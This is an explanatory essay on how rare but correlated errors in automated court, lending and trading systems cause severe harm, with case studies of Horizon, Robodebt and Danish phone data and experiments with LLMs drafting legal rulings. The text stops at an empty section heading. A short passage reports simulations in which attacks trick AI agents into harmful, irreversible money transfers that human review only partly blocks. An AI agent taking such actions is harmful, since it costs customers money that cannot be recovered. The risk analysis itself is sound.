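# Rare but severe errors in automated legal and financial decisions

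## Why a low error rate can still mean a large risk

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people, legal cases or trades, or produces results that people normally adopt. Courts, lenders and trading firms have used such programs for decades. Most of the older ones follow fixed rules or turn a few facts about a person into a score. Recently, some organisations have added large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and can draft a ruling or assess an application written in ordinary prose.

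A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may look at a score that a program computes from the defendant's age and criminal record. A bank's software checks a credit card applicant's credit history and refuses the card within seconds. A pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares, and its broker's program splits the order into hundreds of small purchases so that the price does not jump.

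The bank's software and the broker's program make decisions that take effect without human intervention, while the judge's score only advises. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express this difference as a scale: 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves what the system proposes, and 1 if the system decides alone. In practice, a judge who follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 has nearly handed over the decision, so advice that people normally adopt belongs with automated decisions.

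### Error rate, severity and expected loss

The error rate, p, is the share of a system's decisions that are wrong. Severity, S, is the harm that one wrong decision does, in money or in its effect on a person. Together with the number of decisions they give the expected loss, which is the total harm to expect on average:

expected loss = number of decisions × error rate × average severity

A system is near-perfect when it errs so seldom that people stop expecting errors, roughly 1 case in 1,000 or fewer. Calculating the error rate assumes that people have agreed on a standard for what counts as an error, but they can dispute whether a particular decision was wrong, especially in court.

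Suppose a lender's system handles 100,000 applications a year and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which makes 100 errors. The lender then improves the system until it gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong and, because it now works so well, uses it for 2,000,000 applications a year. The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the volume has grown twentyfold, so the system now makes 200 errors a year. At an average harm of $5,000 per error, the expected annual loss has risen from $500,000 to $1 million.

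Any one applicant now faces a tenth of the old risk, which is a worthwhile improvement. The doubling in errors also includes only those made by the machine. If human staff used to handle the extra 1,900,000 applications and got 1 in 100 wrong, the change has prevented nearly 19,000 errors. Whether beating the average human is enough to justify a system is partly a legal and moral question.

Banks have long calculated expected losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which two Federal Reserve staff members wrote in their own names, starts from the formula in the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital. The expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. A bank builds this average into its interest rates and sets money aside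 for it. It holds capital to cover the unexpected loss, which is the gap between the average and a loss so large that only 1 outcome in 1,000 would exceed it. The same distinction applies to automated decisions, since two systems can have the same expected loss but enormously different losses in a bad year.

### Shared faults

Take two systems that each make 1,000,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.001. In the first, the errors are independent, so that one wrong decision has no bearing on the next. This system will produce about 1,000 errors, give or take 32. (The 32 is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In 19 runs out of 20 the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060.)

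In the second system, a single fault, such as a wrong figure in a table the program consults, affects every decision. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fault is present and all 1,000,000 decisions are wrong; otherwise, none are. The average is again 1,000 errors, although this system never makes exactly 1,000. If each error costs $500, the first system costs its owner about $500,000, which the owner can budget for. The second costs either nothing or $500 million, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 it makes no errors and so looks like the better system.

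Most systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Write r for the correlation between errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together. The variance of the number of errors among N decisions (the square of the standard deviation) is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of Np(1 − p). Its correlation with each of the other N − 1 decisions adds a further rp(1 − p). Statisticians use the formula for results that come in clusters. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, for example, applies it to control groups in toxicology.

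For the two systems above, r = 0 gives a standard deviation of 32 and r = 1 gives about 31,600. A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation to 1,000, which is as large as the average, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 3,160. A tester who looked at a few hundred decisions could not detect a correlation of 0.001.

Making more decisions does not remove the risk either. Dividing the formula by N² gives the variance of the share of decisions that turn out wrong, p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]. As N grows, the (1 − r)/N term shrinks toward zero, but r × p(1 − p) remains. Nagaraj and Lee show the same effect in dollars by simulating a group of AI agents (models that take actions themselves, such as sending payments). A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in 99% of outcomes. In a group of 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 each,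 because high losses for some agents are offset by low losses for others. If all 256 agents run on the same underlying model, the reserve levels off at $782 each. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so the roughly fivefold gap is not an estimate for any bank.

Separate firms may share faults. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a scoring rule which looks best to each decision-maker can produce correlated failures if they all adopt it, leaving everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. There is direct evidence that LLMs share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice tests, the two models picked the same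 wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models and a second supplier may not solve the problem.

Some of this agreement may reflect how hard the questions are. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can agree more often than chance simply because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only identical wrong answers, although a question with one very tempting wrong option would still mislead unrelated models. The cause hardly matters to an unusual applicant who can't get a loan because two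 lenders' systems both misjudged them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When 20 firms each used an LLM picked at random from a common pool, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of those rejections were surely correct, since all the firms advertised the same job and some applicants were unsuited to it, so the 20% is an upper limit on the harm from shared error.

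Agreement among models can be useful when the shared view is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset and replaced traders who bought and sold at random with LLM traders. As the LLMs' share grew, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every LLM the same false commentary that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only LLM traders, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. In a separate experiment with seven models, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. The market was simple and each condition ran only three to five times, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

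### What makes an error severe

Average severity can also be misleading. *How to spot outliers* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in investment banking, draws on earlier findings that banks' extreme operational losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. Failures in risk-calculation systems typically appear as rare but large discrepancies. An average from a few years without large losses is therefore a poor guide to losses in a bad year. Four features contribute most to an error's severity: the system repeats it, it takes effect quickly, it is hard to reverse, and others act on it.

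A clerk who misreads a rule mishandles only their own cases until a colleague notices, but a program with the same misreading applies it to every case in the country. This happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income. Risk can also build up within a single task. Nagaraj and Lee give the chance that an AI agent takes at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. If h is 1 in 1,000, an agent working without a check has a 9.5% chance of taking a harmful action over 100 steps and a 63% chance over 1,000.

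Faster automated decisions leave less time for someone to step in. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites Aldridge and Krawciw (2017), who argue that risk checks at fixed intervals are too slow for trading that happens in microseconds, and that monitoring must keep pace with it.

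How much harm remains after an error depends on whether anyone can repair it. Nagaraj and Lee define severity as the size of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the error in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it after detection. If 9 in 10 errors are detected in time and half of those are repaired, ψ is 0.45 and 55% of the harm remains. For months in prison, ψ is close to zero, since compensation does not return the months. In their simulation of a customer-service agent that can move money, human review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, yet about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in a large, irreversible transfer. That rate is low, but at a million sessions a year it means 660 such transfers.

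The harm from an error can grow without any further mistake, because other people and programs rely on the result. Employers rely on a conviction, lenders rely on a default in a credit file, and trading programs respond to prices that other programs have just moved. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, as a case in which automated systems could each behave as designed and still destabilise the market together.

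| | Courts | Lending | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One ruling affects one case, but a shared score or calculation reaches thousands | One model scores every applicant | One program may send thousands of orders a minute |
| Speed | Days to months, except that custody begins at once | A refusal takes seconds; a bad loan takes months to show | Fractions of a second |
| Reversal | An appeal can return money, never time in custody | The lender can reopen a case, but the house may have gone to another buyer | Exchanges cancel some trades; most losses stand |
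| Others act on it | Police, employers and later courts rely on the record | Other lenders read a wrongly recorded default | Other programs react to the price almost at once |

Of the three areas, trading can repeat an error the most times and the fastest, but its errors mostly cost money and show up in the firm's accounts the same day. A single court error can be very severe, and a defendant who cannot afford an appeal may never be able to expose it. Lending errors are the hardest to notice. A wrong refusal rarely ruins anyone, but a lender can repeat the mistake for years before learning of it, because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

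### Failure, spread and severity

The expected-loss formula has no place for the controls that stand between a wrong output and its consequences. Srivastava and Sah add one. Their framework is Bayesian, which here means that it works with conditional probabilities that an organisation can update as incidents come in, and it splits the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

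P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to actual harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. Under the authors' assumptions, the middle factor, P(H | F, A), equals the probability that a person or system carries out the faulty output. An organisation can influence this probability through approval steps, faster detection and the ability to stop the system. The weakest control determines A, so a system that needs human approval but gives staff no practical way to override it scores as highly automated.

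The paper's worked example is a lender that receives 1,000 applications a month, with failures in 3% of them and an average harm of $50,000 per failure. With little human involvement, 85% of failures go through, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% go through, and the expected loss drops to $225,000. Even if the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000 a month. The numbers are illustrative. The paper calls the example "intentionally stylised" and leaves testing the framework against real incidents to future work.

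The result depends heavily on the 3% failure rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the monthly loss in the same example is $42,500 without review and $7,500 with it, so the reviewers save $35,000 and cost $100,000. On expected loss alone, the lender should dismiss them whenever the failure rate is below about 0.29%. If the failures instead arrive together, as one fault that spoils all 1,000 applications in a rare month, the average saving does not change. But the loss in that month is $42.5 million without review and $7.5 million with it, provided the reviewers still catch 85%. A lender that would go bankrupt at $20 million therefore has a good reason to keep the reviewers, even though they cost more than they save on average.

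The framework assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah doubt this for Knight Capital, where confidence in automation may have discouraged testing. They derive a 98% failure probability from that one loss, which treats a single disaster as an average. Multiplying three averages also underestimates the expected loss when the factors rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated attacks that trick an AI agent, making harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach all at once. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation was $1,775, and the worst 1 session in 1,000 lost more than $373,000. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions and accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. These parameters are again invented, but the same problem can arise without an attacker. In a market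 panic, pricing errors become more frequent just as it becomes harder to trade out of them.

### When the average is enough

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, a change in the kind of cases that arrive does limited damage, because the system does badly only until its developers retrain it on the new cases, and the harm before then is small. Christiano calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes", and admits that he does not quite know how to define it.

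His formal version uses ρ, the largest difference any single decision can make, and k, the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a case. The goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that does what its users want, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Since the value at stake grows with T, the shortfall per decision eventually fades, but only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, starts out small.

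The three domains differ in both ρ and k. A lender that decides 2,000 applications a day, needs 30 days to find and fix a fault, and can do at most $5,000 of harm per applicant has a ρ × k of $300 million, a maximum it would reach only if every decision went wrong. A trading program may have a tiny ρ for each order but an enormous k, since it can send hundreds of thousands of orders before anyone reacts. In a criminal court, ρ is large enough for a single decision to violate the low-stakes condition. Everyday lending is low-stakes in Christiano's sense only if people notice faults quickly. He adds that many small decisions can still do great harm if people cannot understand what the system is doing.

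### Why law neglects rare, extreme harms

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that lawmakers are badly placed to deal with rare, severe harms that averages hide. The title borrows Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is rare, has an extreme impact, and seems predictable only afterwards. According to Kolt, people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook unlikely events however serious they are, and conventional risk analysis encourages officials to set aside harms that look improbable or are hard to measure. Kolt also cites Michael Livermore's work on institutions, which argues that catastrophic risks often fall outside any single agency's responsibility and that elected governments have little reason to prioritize long-term risks. Kolt does not expect companies to address these risks either, because they do not bear the losses when harms spread across society.

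The remedy that bears most directly on expected loss is Kolt's proposal to give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis, the standard method for judging regulations. He rejects the precautionary principle, which puts safety ahead of everything, because doing without a useful technology also has downsides. He turns instead to the maximin rule as Cass Sunstein describes it, under which a regulator picks the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein thinks the rule is generally unsuitable for public policy and reserves it for when nobody can estimate the probabilities of the dangers.

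The probability of a fault that affects many decisions at once is often hard to estimate. A lender can estimate the rate of scattered errors from a sample of old decisions, but past records contain almost no evidence about the chance that next month's software update will corrupt every decision. Ordinary expected loss therefore works well enough for scattered errors, while the case for giving extra weight to the worst outcome is strongest where a large share of all decisions depends on one model or one table.

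Kolt is mostly concerned with harm to whole societies, such as damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions, rather than a wrong sentence or a refused loan. He lists biased recidivism scores (predictions of who will reoffend) and trading failures among the well-documented harms that already receive attention. He was writing about the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. His argument applies most strongly to a fault shared by many courts, banks or trading firms at the same time. He also doubts the usual legal answer, which is to require a person to oversee the system. He argues that at high speed and large scale, the people needed would cost too much, and the expense could price out those who already cannot afford a lawyer or an adviser.

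## Computer evidence and automated debts in the legal system

A shared fault can do particular damage in law, because a court or an agency can turn a wrong figure into a debt or a conviction. This has happened on a large scale in Britain, Australia and Denmark since 1999. Britain's Post Office relied on defective accounting software. Australia's welfare department used software that worked as officials specified but applied an unlawful rule. The Danish police damaged phone records while converting them to a common format.

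### Horizon's false shortfalls

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed shopkeepers, run most of Britain's post offices and answer to the Post Office for the money in their branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Staff entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much the branch should be holding. The subpostmaster then counted the money, and if there was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

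If a branch receives £8,000 in cash and a fault makes Horizon record the delivery twice, the accounts include £8,000 that never arrived, and an accurate count of the cash comes out £8,000 short. In the accounts, this looks the same as theft. The Post Office could prosecute in its own name, so the organisation claiming the money also investigated the loss and decided whether to press charges. Some subpostmasters who could not explain a shortfall signed accounts that hid it, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

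Courts convicted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe's LBC article *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The Law Gazette puts the figure above 900. The counts differ partly because prosecutors other than the Post Office brought some of the cases. Lloyd estimates in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, some lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

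The subpostmasters noticed the problem first, but each could see only their own branch. More than 500 eventually sued together, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that defects in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed a first large group of convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024, 25 years after Horizon was introduced.

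By the end of September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million in redress to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Roughly 14 times as many people were paid as were wrongly prosecuted, because many subpostmasters had covered false shortfalls with their own money without being charged. In November 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects, Rowe reported, and the public inquiry had not yet published its final report.

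### The presumption that a computer was working

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a document from a computer had to prove that the computer was working properly and that nobody had used it improperly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains that this requirement came from section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, decided that the section served "no useful purpose". Prosecutions could fail on a technicality because of it, and the Law Gazette describes the Post Office as one of those that wanted it gone. Parliament repealed it through section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999.

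The courts then returned to the common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. Under these rules, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant who has no evidence of a fault cannot make the prosecution prove anything about the computer. For this reason the barrister Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that repeal in practice reversed the burden of proof.

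The older rule covered "mechanical instruments", and the Law Commission assumed that the phrase included computers. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, says that the commission wrongly reasoned from simple breath-alcohol testers. A breath tester takes one measurement, and its operator can check it against a sample of known strength. Horizon linked thousands of branches and changed with every update, and a fault could affect one branch on one day and no others. Mason also quotes James Christie on an error in an ordinary system. Christie bought a fish supper at a café in Girvan, Scotland, but his bank statement placed him at a café with a similar name in Devon, 450 miles away, which he said could have given him an alibi.

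How much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions is debatable. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. But prosecutors seldom need to quote a rule that spares them from proving something, because the question does not come up. The presumption also made the failure to disclose evidence more damaging, because subpostmasters had to point to a fault while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of faults.

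The ministry's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from January to April. A duty to prove that every device works would slow down many ordinary cases, since fraud trials can involve thousands of digital documents. The ministry therefore asked whether to separate text messages and social media posts from evidence that software itself generates.

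Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers tried to change the law sooner, through Amendment 61 to a bill on victims and courts (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would have set conditions that computer evidence must meet before a court admits it. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it, partly because AI-generated material is reaching the courts (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). By 10 March 2026 the Lords were discussing whether to pursue the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. In Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, one speaker objected that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

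### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's welfare department pays benefits each fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office often has only their annual income. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, compared the incomes people had reported to the department with the tax office's figures. Where the two did not match, the program could divide the annual total evenly among the 26 fortnights and recalculate the person's benefits from that average.

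In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (in Australian dollars). Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and they lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, a total of $26,000. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income.

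| | Income, July–December | Income, January–June | Benefit due, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $2,000 a fortnight | $0 | 13 × $500 = $6,500 |
| After averaging | $1,000 a fortnight | $1,000 a fortnight | 13 × $50 = $650 |

With an averaged income of $1,000, the benefit falls by half of $900, to $50. The calculated overpayment is therefore $5,850, although the woman was entitled to every dollar she received.

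The department wrote to people asking them to explain the mismatch. If they did not answer, or could no longer find their payslips, the averaged figure could become a debt without any court examining it. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, so some people had to account for earnings from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability or distress kept some people from replying. The department was supposed to spare or assist vulnerable people, but the markers that identified them often lapsed. In some cases private debt collectors took over collection.

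Unlike Horizon's defects, the flaw was public almost from the start, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy criticism. A tribunal later rejected averaging in numerous cases, but those rulings helped only the people who appealed. The New Daily (2023) describes evidence that officials also ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful because an average does not show what a person earned in a given fortnight. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that involved averaging.

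The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, reported in July 2023. The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily reports that the department recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 of them, or about $2,000 each. The government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but does not say whom it counts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the report's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

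### The Danish phone data

Danish police can get a court order for a phone company's records of who contacted whom, when, and through which mast. The companies keep these records to bill customers and run their networks, and each uses its own format. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) reports that police received data in 100 formats between 2011 and 2019, with 30 ways of writing a date. From November 2010 a unit of the national police, the Telecenter, used its own program to convert the files into one format before sending them to investigators.

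The program had a timer, set for example to one hour, so that files went out quickly. When the time was up, the program sent the file without the remaining rows, even if it had not finished converting it. Each row recorded a call, a text message or another activity, so a person who claimed to have been at home might lose the only record that supported the claim and appear to be lying. A later update also made the program skip parts of some files. Another fault moved masts on the map by about 220 metres, which would rarely matter, since a phone does not always connect to the nearest mast.

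Some of the companies' own records were also wrong. They had moved certain masts without updating the positions, and one newspaper found a mast whose listed address was more than 100 kilometres from its coordinates.

Investigators and prosecutors treated the converted files as complete, and prosecutors used them in court. Police districts reported oddities, but an independent control and steering group found in its *Afrapportering* (2021) that the Telecenter usually attributed these to temporary technical trouble or user error. The police corrected the main conversion fault in March 2019, but courts and defence lawyers received no written notice until 13 June. The national police later told Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that they had wanted a clearer picture first and that checking cases had taken longer than expected.

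The police first listed 10,776 cases from 2012 to 2019 for examination. The authorities later extended the period back to November 2010, and the Danish parliament received a final count of about 12,700 cases with phone data. In August 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions banned phone data from trials and detention hearings for two months. About 30 people were released from pre-trial detention as a result, according to *Danish data retention* (2019) by EDRi, a European digital rights organisation. Their release does not mean that the data in each case was wrong.

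A special task force then reviewed about 5,000 closed cases in which the defendant had denied guilt and gone to prison. *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (2021), from the Director of Public Prosecutions (Rigsadvokaten), reports that the task force found no case to reopen. The control and steering group agreed, and said this was probably because Danish courts do not convict on phone data alone.

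This is fairly good evidence that the errors sent few people to prison, but it doesn't prove that they sent no one. The police and prosecutors reviewed their own work, and the independent group re-examined about 120 of the task force's cases. If the task force had wrongly cleared 1 case in 100, or about 50 in all, a random sample of 120 would have had about a 30% chance of including none of them. In 24 cases, neither the raw nor the converted data still existed. The review also left out people who had pleaded guilty, some of whom might have done so because the phone data seemed to contradict their accounts.

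Denmark has since set up an independent body to supervise technical evidence. It began work under a law that took effect on 1 January 2022, according to Folketinget.

### Why ordinary cases did not expose the faults

All three systems would usually have passed a test that compared their output with the right answer in typical cases, though for different reasons.

Horizon's faults were rare among all the accounts it kept, but prosecutors did not choose accounts at random. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month for 15 years, which makes 1.8 million balances, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000. That gives 180 false shortfalls. If theft causes large shortfalls equally often, there are also 180 real ones. Horizon is then wrong in only 0.01% of balances, yet half of the large shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who opens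 a file for every large shortfall excludes almost all the correct balances but includes every false shortfall. Errors make up a larger share of prosecutions than of all records whenever they look like a rare offence and only suspicious cases go to court.

More testing of Robodebt's software would not have helped, because the program followed its instructions. The fault was the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. If the woman in the example had earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, averaging would have given the right answer. It fails for people with irregular earnings, including many who need welfare for part of a year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness's article in The Conversation, notes that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. To find the error,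 officials would have had to check the debts against fortnightly payslips, or ask whether the law allowed averaging and act on the answer.

EDRi explains that the Danish timer mainly damaged large requests, such as those for the records of every phone that used a certain mast. Small files finished converting in time, so a test with a small file would have shown no errors. When police later compared the data by computer, they found errors in 1,939 of about 38,000 requests, or 5%. That is about 50 times the rate at which people might reasonably stop expecting errors, but they had stopped expecting them because a missing row leaves no visible gap in a list of calls.

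Counting the rows before and after conversion would have caught most of the missing data, but the Telecenter recommended this only from November 2018. The check could not have detected a mast recorded in the wrong place or a call record that the phone company had never supplied.

### Why a defendant could hardly prove a fault

People affected by these errors knew that something was wrong, at least when the result contradicted what they had done. This did not help them much, because they needed evidence about the system and had evidence only about themselves. A subpostmaster could say that no money was missing, but a guilty one could have said that too. The same unexplained shortfalls at other branches were stronger evidence, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu were in a position to see them. Post Office Scandal cites two people who could not show that Horizon was at fault: Seema Misra, who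 went to prison, and Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued.

Legal help does not remove the difficulty. Mason represented a man called Job, who sued a bank in 2009 over £2,100 that someone had withdrawn from cash machines. Mason expected the bank to argue that courts should presume its systems reliable. His only answer was a page and a half of his own research, in a book he did not expect the judge to know. Few defendants have a lawyer who has written on the subject, and £2,100 is too little to justify paying an expert to study a bank's software.

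Thirteen people in Denmark asked a special court to reopen their cases because of the phone data. By late April 2021 it had refused 11 of them, one case had closed without a reopening, and one was pending. The control and steering group noted that most of the applicants had pointed to the general problems with phone data without identifying a specific error in their own records. Missing rows are hard for an applicant to identify, and the group checked the data itself in those cases. The state offered to pay for lawyers, usually for two hours' work, but had received only four claims for payment by the same date.

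The records needed to contest an error may be lost over time. Danish phone companies must keep their records for only a year, after which a defendant depends on the police's copy. A welfare recipient may no longer have payslips from a job five years ago. Courts can also lose evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions revelations that the courts service in England and Wales had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

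The Post Office's older accounting software, Capture, which some branches used between 1992 and 2000, is still in dispute. The advisory firm Kroll found in 2024 that it was probably faulty too, and two convictions involving it have reached the Court of Appeal. In May 2026 the Post Office's chairman defended the decision to oppose the appeals. He said it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence, according to Flinders in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. The government's advisory board on Horizon compensation replied in June that the Post Office should not contest the appeals because it had caused the injustice.

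## Rulings and awards drafted by AI

Horizon and Robodebt produced figures, and people in courts and agencies drew legal conclusions from them. LLMs can now draft such conclusions. Some models have followed the law more faithfully than judges did in experiments, but judges have also issued orders in real cases that cited nonexistent decisions.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a choice-of-law problem that 61 US federal judges had worked through in an earlier experiment. When a dispute involves two states whose laws differ, the court must first decide which state's law applies, and the answer can settle who wins. Some courts use a firm rule, such as applying the law of the place where an accident happened. Others use a looser standard and ask which state has the closer connection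 to the dispute.

Some versions of the experiment used a rule and others used a standard. An answer counted as correct if it followed the law that the governing test pointed to. GPT-5 was correct 100% of the time and the judges 52% of the time, or about 32 of the 61. According to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, although the difference could have been due to chance, and they made errors even with a rule. With only 61 judges, the true figure for federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 65%, still far below the model's score.

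This is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a stated legal test reliably, but it can't show that the model errs in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. All the versions came from one scenario, so a model that understands one of them will probably understand the rest. Running that scenario 1,000 times would mostly measure how consistently the model solves it. To support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 different cases without a mistake. Those cases would have to resemble the ones courts receive, with disputed facts, missing documents and precedents that nobody has pointed out to the judge.

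The scoring behind the judges' 48% treats every departure from the test as a mistake, but Posner and Saran think that some departures may have value, because a judge may see that a rule gives an unfair result in a particular case. Their evidence comes from their 2025 paper *Judge AI*, in which they gave an older model, GPT-4o, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved like the model. Rewording the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide more like a judge.

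In April 2026 Posner asked a lecture audience whether they would want law students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He argued that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judges. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. If he is right, reading the reasoning in a draft ruling may not show a reviewer how the model reached its decision.

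The case for human departures is weaker than it sounds, though. Sympathy for one defendant can mean harshness toward another who did the same thing. Posner also said that some judges in the choice-of-law experiment made plain factual or legal errors, so wisdom doesn't explain all of the 48%, and the scores don't distinguish wise departures from mistakes.

### Opposite advice on the same contract

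A model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong, and some legal questions have no agreed answer. Under the theory of efficient breach, a company may break a contract when a better opportunity comes along, as long as it fully compensates the other side. Some legal scholars regard this as a legitimate choice between performing and paying, while others regard it as breaking a promise.

Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five models on whether to break a contract. Without an instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Google's Gemini Pro and 3.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The recommendations differed even though all five models calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001.

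Small changes to the request also mattered. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's at its ceiling. A clause that fixed the compensation in advance made the models more likely to recommend a breach, by 8.9 points on average. Such clauses had the same effect on human subjects in earlier experiments.

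Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software, and the experiment tested advice to a client, so its results may not carry over to rulings. Still, if many courts or arbitrators used one model, its leaning could settle every close case in the same direction. Human judges have leanings too, but they vary, and appeals expose their disagreements. Rizner recommends checking important advice on several systems, disclosing the model and the instructions, and letting the parties to a contract agree on a "model of record" in advance. Checking a second model would give useful warning on questions like this one, where the models disagreed sharply, but it would help less with the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found.

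### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

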